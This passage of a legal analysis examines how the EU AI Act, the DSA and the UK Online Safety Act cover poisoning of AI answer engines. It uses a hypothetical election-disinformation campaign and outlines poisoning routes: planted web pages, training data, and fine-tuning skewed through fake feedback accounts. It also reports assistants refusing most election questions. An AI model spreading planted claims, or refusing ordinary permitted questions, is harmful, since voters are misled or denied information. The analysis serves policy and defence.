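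The requirements will not protect employers until 2 December 2027, when they start to apply to recruitment systems. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly.

### Transparency duties, including the poisoner's

Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the Omnibus deferred only the duty to mark generated content. Neither duty requires an assistant to show its sources, so a user can know that ChatGPT is a machine without knowing who planted a claim in its answer.

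Article 50(4) is more interesting because it can bind the people who poison AI answers. Anyone who professionally uses AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The rule also covers users outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. The operators of a fake newspaper in Crimea will ignore it, but a marketing agency in Lyon that fills fifty sites with supposedly independent, AI-written health advice has more to lose by ignoring it. The agency could still hire someone to skim the articles to claim the exception.

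### A poisoned model inside a search engine

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model embedded in a designated very large online platform or search engine is subject to the DSA's risk-management rules, and the corresponding duties in the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled". The presumption ends if significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge and are identified in the model.

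Suppose a search engine's model learned from planted pages that citizens living abroad cannot vote by post. Under the AI Act, the provider can claim the presumption, because harm to elections is one of the DSA's systemic risks. The DSA contains no matching presumption, so the provider cannot skip the risk by arguing that the AI Act covers it. On paper, then, the two laws cannot each leave the risk to the other, because the DSA has to deal with it. Recital 32 of the Omnibus supports this reading, calling the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing such systems.

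This can still go wrong in practice. The model in Bing's Copilot comes from OpenAI, and Çetin and colleagues note that safeguards such as data filtering are largely up to OpenAI, while Microsoft has the DSA duties. OpenAI could point to the presumption, and Microsoft could say that it never saw the training data. Neither argument is legally sound. The presumption applies only "to the extent that" the model is embedded in a designated service, so it does not cover OpenAI's use of the same model in other products, and Microsoft must assess Bing's risks even if another company built the components. But a regulator who asks only Microsoft may learn nothing about the training data, even if Microsoft answers honestly.

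A single company can also leave this gap between its two assessments. If OpenAI's DSA assessment covers only live retrieval, and its AI Act assessment refers back to it, neither examines what the model learned in training. The exception for new risks does not help, because it applies only to risks that someone has identified. The Commission can prevent this by reading the two assessments together. It can also reject the presumption, since Article 55 itself contains no such exemption. Even if the Commission accepts the presumption, it should not extend it to training records, incident reports or cybersecurity, because the DSA's risk rules contain no corresponding duties.

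Neither law would impose a risk duty if both were read narrowly. If the DSA does not cover answers written without a search, the presumption does not apply to those answers and Article 55 of the AI Act applies in full. OpenAI could then argue that repeating a planted claim is not a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. If the Commission or a court accepted both narrow readings, nobody would have to assess the risk that ChatGPT, answering without a search, tells voters abroad that they cannot vote by post.

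### What the AI Office gained from the Omnibus

The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that are, or are part of, a designated very large service. With a few exceptions, it also supervises systems whose maker developed the underlying model. ChatGPT qualifies on both grounds. The Gemini app and Claude are not designated under the DSA but qualify on the second ground. National authorities still supervise a retailer's assistant built on OpenAI's model.

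These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The AI Office can demand information and access to a system, inspect premises, make commitments binding and order a company to keep its records. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will. EduVerse's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the maximum fine for most breaches, including those by model providers, as 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 600 million, half the DSA maximum.

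The AI Office has powers over answer engines but few rules to enforce. ChatGPT is not a high-risk system, so few of the Act's duties apply to the product itself. Apart from the transparency rules, the main one is Article 5's ban on certain practices, including AI that uses purposefully deceptive techniques and causes significant harm. An assistant manipulated through the web pages it reads hardly fits that ban, because the deception is in the pages. The useful duties apply to the model, and the Commission already supervised those.

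Recital 32 of the Omnibus lets officials use information obtained under one law to enforce the other "only provided the undertaking agrees". Suppose the AI Office learned from OpenAI's technical documentation that the company had never filtered out known propaganda sites. DSA officials may ask the AI Office for its opinion on a risk assessment, but without OpenAI's consent they could not build a case on that documentation and would have to request the same facts again under the DSA. This protects companies from incriminating themselves in one procedure by cooperating in another, but it slows enforcement, even though the AI Office and the DSA team both belong to the Commission.

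### Four routes, two laws

| Route | DSA | AI Act | Who may escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live retrieval | Risk duties apply to designated services | Little beyond testing the model, if poisoning counts as a systemic risk | Assistants below 45 million search users |
| Training data | Applies where the claim affects a search, disputed for answers from memory | Records under Article 53, and Article 55 if poisoning counts as a systemic risk | A provider that records weak filtering and does no more |
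| Fine-tuning data | Applies if the provider tunes the model for a designated service | The model's provider keeps its duties, but an outside company seldom acquires them | A company that tunes a model on planted reviews |
| A downstream product | Applies only if the product is, or is part of, a designated service | The model's provider must supply documentation, and Article 15 applies if the product is high-risk | A retailer's ordinary chatbot |

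Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI trains on some users' conversations unless they opt out, so a seller could poison this training by running many ChatGPT accounts that praise answers recommending its product. Running those accounts would be inauthentic use of the service, which Article 34(2) of the DSA covers even on the narrowest reading of manipulation.

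Outside companies also fine-tune models for their own products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they become providers of a general-purpose model only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the original took 5 × 10²⁵ operations and a retailer used 10²¹ to tune it on customer reviews, the retailer would need nearly 17,000 times as much computation to become a provider. Articles 53 and 55 would therefore not require the retailer to check whether the reviews were fake.

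Article 53 gives downstream companies some help by requiring OpenAI to tell them about the model's capabilities and limits, including the origin of its training data. If the product is high-risk, the amended Article 25 also requires a written agreement on the information and technical access that the product's provider needs. A company that runs an ordinary shopping chatbot gets only the documentation and doesn't have to read it.

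### Whether to extend DSA-style oversight

Çetin and colleagues would close these gaps by pairing the AI Act with DSA-style oversight of every AI search product, however a company deploys it. They compared Copilot inside Bing, the separate Gemini app and ChatGPT, and found that the three had different legal positions despite doing much the same thing. They suspect that Google kept Gemini apart from its search engine partly to limit its obligations, but they offer no internal evidence for this. ChatGPT has since been designated, so their main example no longer applies, but Gemini, Claude and Perplexity are still examples.

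Çetin and colleagues' best argument is that assistants change after release. On 10 July 2025, Grok's answer for the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. A day later it was low birth rates, because xAI had changed Grok's standing instructions. No test before release could have detected that change. A provider can switch off a filter against planted pages just as quickly. They add that the AI Act gives outside researchers no access comparable to the DSA's, so the public depends on the Commission to ask the right questions.

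But they draw too sharp a line between the AI Act, as covering products before release, and the DSA, as covering them afterwards. Article 55 of the AI Act also covers risks from a model's use, and the DSA requires an assessment before some new features launch. Stanusch and colleagues go further, claiming that the AI Act does not address information-related harms at all. They rely on an article from 2023, before legislators had finished the rules for general-purpose models. Their claim is now too strong, but it is still nearly true for planted pages because the Act defines systemic risk narrowly.

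One objection to double regulation is the cost of compliance, since OpenAI could have to assess the same model under two definitions of systemic risk, for two teams of officials who might disagree. In recital 4 of the Omnibus, legislators wanted to avoid "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement", and under recital 32, authorities should take account of earlier fines for the same conduct. Another objection is that an assistant with 200,000 users cannot do as much damage as ChatGPT, and a yearly audit might cost more than the assistant earns.

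These objections are convincing against giving every assistant the full set of DSA duties, but much weaker against some of the smaller steps that Çetin and colleagues propose. One is Commission guidance on how the two laws divide responsibility between the company that trains a model and the company that runs the service, which would settle who has to examine the training data behind Copilot. Another is to let users and trusted organisations report problems to the provider of any AI search product, as they can to online platforms. The DSA's reporting system covers only illegal content, so it would have to change before a fact-checker could use it to report a lawful but false page about heat pumps.

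Legislators could also add a rule about outputs to the AI Act, as they did in July 2026 for fake intimate images. The new ban covers systems that were never meant to produce such images, if this is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A similar duty could apply to planted claims on known topics, whatever the size of the assistant. It would be harder to draft because officials would have to decide which claims are false, a less clear-cut question than whether an image undresses a real person.

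## One poisoning campaign against search results and against generated answers

Suppose an EU country holds an election on Sunday 16 May 2027. On 25 April, forty websites named after invented local newspapers publish the same article. It claims that voters will need a passport because polling stations no longer accept identity cards. The claim is false, and the electoral authority's website lists both documents as valid. Someone who believes the article and has no passport may stay at home.

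A voter could see the claim in five places: Google's list of links, the AI Overview above that list, a ChatGPT answer based on a web search, a ChatGPT answer generated without a search, and an answer from a small web-searching assistant with 3 million EU users. The table shows how the DSA would apply to each. Profiling means analysing personal data to predict what someone wants or will do.

| Place | Risk duties (Articles 34 and 35) | Option without profiling (Article 38) | Notices about illegal content (Article 16) | Exemption for other people's content (Articles 4 to 6) |
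|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's list of links | Apply | Applies | Only the sites' web hosts must accept them | Probably available, on unsettled grounds |
| AI Overview | Apply, as part of Google Search | Probably applies to the choice of pages | Web hosts only | Doubtful |
| ChatGPT with search | Apply | Probably applies to the choice of pages | Web hosts only | Doubtful |
| ChatGPT from memory | Disputed | Probably does not apply | No page to report | Unlikely |
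| Small assistant with search | Do not apply | Does not apply | Web hosts only | Doubtful |

### What the voter sees

On Google's list, the planted articles appear beside other results, probably including the electoral authority's page, and the voter chooses which to open. In the other four places, the voter reads a single text whose content the model has already selected, and few readers check it. A Verfassungsblog essay cites research by the company TollBit, which found that click-through rates from chatbots are 95.7% lower than from traditional search. The essay takes this figure from the News Media Alliance, a publishers' lobby group with an interest in showing a large drop, but even a much smaller drop would leave most answers unchecked.

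The operators can mislead someone through search results only if that person opens one of their articles or at least reads the extract below the link. A generated answer can mislead the person without either step, as long as the software picks one of the operators' pages and the model treats its claims as true.

The forty sites come too late for ChatGPT's training data unless OpenAI updates the model within the three weeks, so an answer from memory will probably give the older, correct rule. The dispute over the narrow and wide readings of the designation therefore matters little for this campaign. It would matter if the operators had started a year earlier, because the claim could then have entered the training data. Answers from memory can also mislead voters when nobody has planted anything. If the country really had stopped accepting identity cards that spring, a model trained before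 the change would give the old rule.

### Spam policies

Google's spam policies give it good grounds to act against the forty sites. They ban "scaled content abuse", which means making many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, for example by setting up several sites to hide how much of the content is mass-produced. They also ban republishing other sites' articles without adding anything. Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. A reviewer can impose a manual action, a penalty that lowers a site in the results or removes it. Anyone can report a site, but Google uses the reports to improve its detection systems and sets no deadline for acting on them. If the operators move to new domains, Google can treat that as circumvention and remove more of their material.

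Google can apply these rules without deciding whether the article is true. A reviewer who doesn't know the country's election law can still see that forty sites carry the same text. But a single well-made site with the same false claim would probably break none of the rules, unless it posed as the electoral authority, which Google's ban on imposter sites would cover.

Google's spam policies now clearly cover generated summaries too. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the clarification to 15 May 2026 and notes that it applies existing rules without adding new ones. Google could therefore use one policy to clean up both the search results and the AI Overview. But a manual action by Google does not remove the sites from other companies' indexes, so ChatGPT might still find them through another search provider. OpenAI would have to discover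 the network itself or learn about it from someone else.

The operators could also rent space on an established site, such as the sponsored pages of a regional newspaper, to benefit from its good ranking. Google can take manual action against this practice under its site reputation policy, except in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), where it has lifted all such actions. There it may now rank the rented pages on their own merits, separately from the rest of the newspaper's site, but it does not penalise them for the rental. Its other spam rules still apply, so it could act if the same text appeared on dozens of newspapers' sites. If the operators rented space on only one or two, a voter in the EU would have less protection than a voter in Britain.

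Google has a better procedure for honest sites that it penalises by mistake. When it penalises a site under its site reputation policy, it notifies the owner, who can ask for reconsideration. In the European Economic Area, Google promises to answer these requests quickly and in more detail, and owners can take the dispute to an outside body. An answer engine could offer the same to owners of sites it excludes from retrieval.

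### Ranking transparency

Article 27 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) does not help a fact-checker who wants to know why a search engine ranks a planted article fourth. It requires platforms to explain in their terms the main criteria by which their recommender systems select and order information, but it does not bind search engines. The definition of a recommender system includes results that follow a user's search, but only on a platform. TikTok therefore has to explain how its search box ranks videos, while the DSA does not require Google or OpenAI to explain how they rank web pages.

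Article 38 is easy to misread because two versions of its text are in circulation. The version the Council published in September 2022 requires only very large platforms to offer an option without profiling for each recommender system. The version Prighter reproduces also names very large search engines, and a European Parliament summary confirms that they have this duty. A search company could still argue that it has no recommender system, since the definition mentions only platforms. A court would probably reject that argument because it would make Article 38's reference to search engines pointless.

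Switching off profiling would not remove the forty sites, because they target a question any voter might ask, but it would help people investigating the campaign. Two testers in different cities would be more likely to see the same results, and could rule out their own search histories as the reason a planted article ranked high. The equivalent for ChatGPT would be an option that stops it from using a person's earlier chats to choose sources, though the wording of its answers would still vary.

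An older law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1150 on fairness towards business users, requires search engines to publish the main parameters of their ranking. It has no 45-million-user threshold, so it could also apply to the small assistant. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing it. Even where it applies, a general description of relevance and quality would not explain why one planted article came fourth.

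### Notices and court orders

Article 16 requires hosting services to let anyone report illegal content. Search engines have no such duty under the DSA, so a fact-checker would have to report the forty articles to the companies that host the sites and give the exact address of each article. Whether the articles are illegal depends on national law, for instance on whether the country bans deceiving voters about how to vote.

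Such a notice gives the host actual knowledge if a diligent host could see that the article is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A host that then leaves the article online can lose its exemption from liability. But the DSA binds only hosts with a substantial connection to the EU, and a website being accessible there does not establish one. The operators can rent servers from a company that has no customers in the EU and ignores the notices.

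If the host deletes the article, every service that fetches the page afresh will stop finding it. This helps the list, the AI Overview, ChatGPT search and the small assistant, and their providers don't have to do anything, though stored copies may last a little longer.

Reporting an answer would achieve much less. According to Verfassungsblog, ChatGPT search is a hosting service because it stores users' feedback to personalise results. Even if that is right, OpenAI could delete the passport answer, which exists only in one person's chat, and generate the same sentence for somebody else a minute later. Çetin and colleagues write that a platform can take down existing content, but a provider has to prevent or redirect generated content as it is created.

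Courts and authorities can also issue orders, and the DSA's rules on orders apply to intermediaries of any size. Under Article 9, a company that receives an order to act against specific illegal content must tell the authority without undue delay what it has done. The power to issue the order has to come from national law or other EU law, not the DSA. If national law allows it, an election court could order Google, OpenAI and the small assistant to stop using the forty addresses, normally with effect only in its own country. If a site has many pages removed from Google by court order, its other pages can also rank lower.

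A court would find it harder to forbid the passport claim itself. Its order must enable the company to find the illegal content, for example by listing exact web addresses, and an answer that ChatGPT has not yet generated has no address. The court would also have to respect the ban on general monitoring, although recital 30 permits monitoring in a specific case.

### Liability for generated text

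Çetin and colleagues point out that a search engine can blame harmful results on the people who published them, while an AI service also writes the text and should therefore bear a different responsibility. The DSA supports this distinction. Articles 4 to 6 exempt conduits, caches and hosts from liability for information that a recipient of the service provides. The owners of the forty sites did not give their article to OpenAI as users of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's model wrote the sentence about passports. The exemptions for conduits and caches also require the provider not to modify the information, and a summary modifies it by definition. An extract shown unchanged beside a link has a better claim to protection.

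The Next Web expects that a regulator will eventually have to decide whether a company is responsible for a sentence its model wrote. If the answer is yes, OpenAI will lack a defence, but claimants will still have to prove a breach of national law before it owes them money. The question is separate from the risk duties, because recital 41 makes the DSA's due diligence obligations independent of liability.

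Liability would give providers little incentive to guard against this campaign. The article defames nobody, and a voter who stayed at home because of it has lost no money. The EU's new product liability rules cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. The risk duties suit the case better, because the Commission can fine a provider for poor safeguards without identifying a voter who suffered a loss.

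If the forty sites instead claimed that a named candidate had a conviction for fraud, the candidate could ask a court to stop ChatGPT from repeating it. A court might act within days, while Verfassungsblog estimates that DSA investigations take 18 to 24 months. The heat pump manufacturer whose rival planted false claims could sue over lost sales. Liability does not depend on the number of users, so it can also apply to the small assistant.

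Liability has disadvantages even in those cases. The victim has to learn about an answer that perhaps only one stranger has read. A provider that fears lawsuits may also make its assistant refuse to discuss any living politician, since few users could sue over a missing answer. Under Article 35, by contrast, the largest services must consider how their measures affect fundamental rights, including freedom of information. Liability is therefore a stronger incentive than the risk duties when a falsehood harms an identifiable person or company, but a weaker one when it harms voters or patients in general.

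Losing the exemption might even make filtering easier. Intermediaries have long worried that they could lose their protection by checking content, though Article 7 provides that voluntary checks in good faith will not have that effect. A company already responsible for its model's text has no such protection to lose.

### Checking the final text

An answer engine is easier to police than a results page in one respect, because a single company controls the final text. If Google removes 36 of the forty sites, the other four can still take four places on the results page, and a voter has to open only one of them to read the passport claim. Now suppose ChatGPT would give 2,000 voters an answer containing the claim, but OpenAI checks finished answers and blocks 90% of those that contain it. Only 200 voters would then read the claim, and the check would work equally well if the operators launched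 a forty-first site or inserted the claim into a Wikipedia article.

OpenAI has already built systems that can inspect answers in this way. According to Çetin and colleagues, its documentation for GPT-5, a model released in 2025, describes automated systems that scan users' prompts, the model's output and its calls to outside tools, and block unsafe material in real time. A check for false voting rules could work similarly. It would need to distinguish an answer that repeats the passport claim from one that warns against it, though both use nearly the same words. It would also need to recognise the claim in every language voters use, including those of minorities and recent immigrants.

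Because one company controls the text, however, voters' protection depends on that company's choices. Çetin and colleagues call such a system both "the creator and the censor". Before the 2024 European Parliament elections, AI Forensics found that Gemini refused to answer election questions about 98% of the time, Copilot about half the time and ChatGPT hardly ever. Outsiders can check whether the planted sites are still in Google's list, but they have to question ChatGPT many times to learn whether a filter works, and again a week later to learn whether OpenAI has kept it.

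### The small assistant

The DSA does not require the small assistant's provider to look for the forty sites. If the assistant is an intermediary service, its provider has only the basic duties that apply below the threshold, such as writing clear terms and publishing user numbers.

A member state cannot easily add its own risk duties. Under Recital 9, the DSA fully harmonises the rules for intermediaries, so governments should not impose further national requirements on the same matters. They might have more freedom to regulate an assistant that never searches, because the harmonisation does not cover services that are not intermediaries. Other EU laws, including the AI Act, would still limit what they could do.

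The small assistant may get some protection from larger companies. If it gets its search results from Bing, it benefits whenever Microsoft removes a planted site from the index. Search Engine Journal reports that a July 2026 decision on the Digital Markets Act may also entitle chatbots that search the web to Google's search data, provided they count as search engines under that law. Data on what people search for and click could help a small provider notice that forty supposed newspapers have almost no readers. A company that calls itself a search engine to get this data would find it harder to deny being one under the DSA.

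### The United Kingdom

The basic duties in the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 apply to search services of any size with sufficient links to the UK. In an open letter in November 2024, the regulator Ofcom said that generative AI tools count as search services if they search more than one website or database. This includes tools that add to the results of an existing search engine. The UK definition is much wider than the DSA's, so an assistant that searches only two approved newspapers would fall under the UK law but probably not under the DSA's search engine rules.

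Since March 2025, providers of these services have had to take proportionate measures against illegal content, based on an assessment of the risk that users will encounter it. Under its codes of practice, Ofcom expects more from services with over 7 million monthly UK users, but the provider of a small assistant still has to do the assessment. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so a small company could face a fine larger than its annual income.

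These duties mainly concern illegal content. Parliament dropped a plan to make services assess material that is lawful but harmful to adults, so the duties apply to a false claim about voting only if it breaks a law that the Act covers. One such law is the National Security Act 2023, which created the offence of foreign interference. The offence can consist of misrepresentation on behalf of a foreign state that is meant to influence how people take part in politics. It is a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, so services must work to keep such content away from users before anyone reports it.

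Suppose the forty sites targeted a British election with the claim that voters can use only a passport as ID. If a foreign intelligence service ran the sites, the article would probably be foreign interference, and even the small assistant's provider would have to reduce the chance that users see the claim. If a British activist with no link to a foreign state ran them, the article would not be foreign interference, and the provider might have no such duty unless the article broke another law that the Act covers.

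A provider therefore has to judge who is behind the sites. It needs only reasonable grounds to infer that someone has committed the offence, not proof, but three weeks is little time to gather them. Under the DSA, whether Google and OpenAI must assess the risk does not depend on who operates the sites.

The UK's Online Safety Act also has a gap for answers that chatbots generate without searching the web. Ofcom interprets the Act as excluding chatbots that do not search the web, do not let users share content with each other and cannot generate pornography. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.
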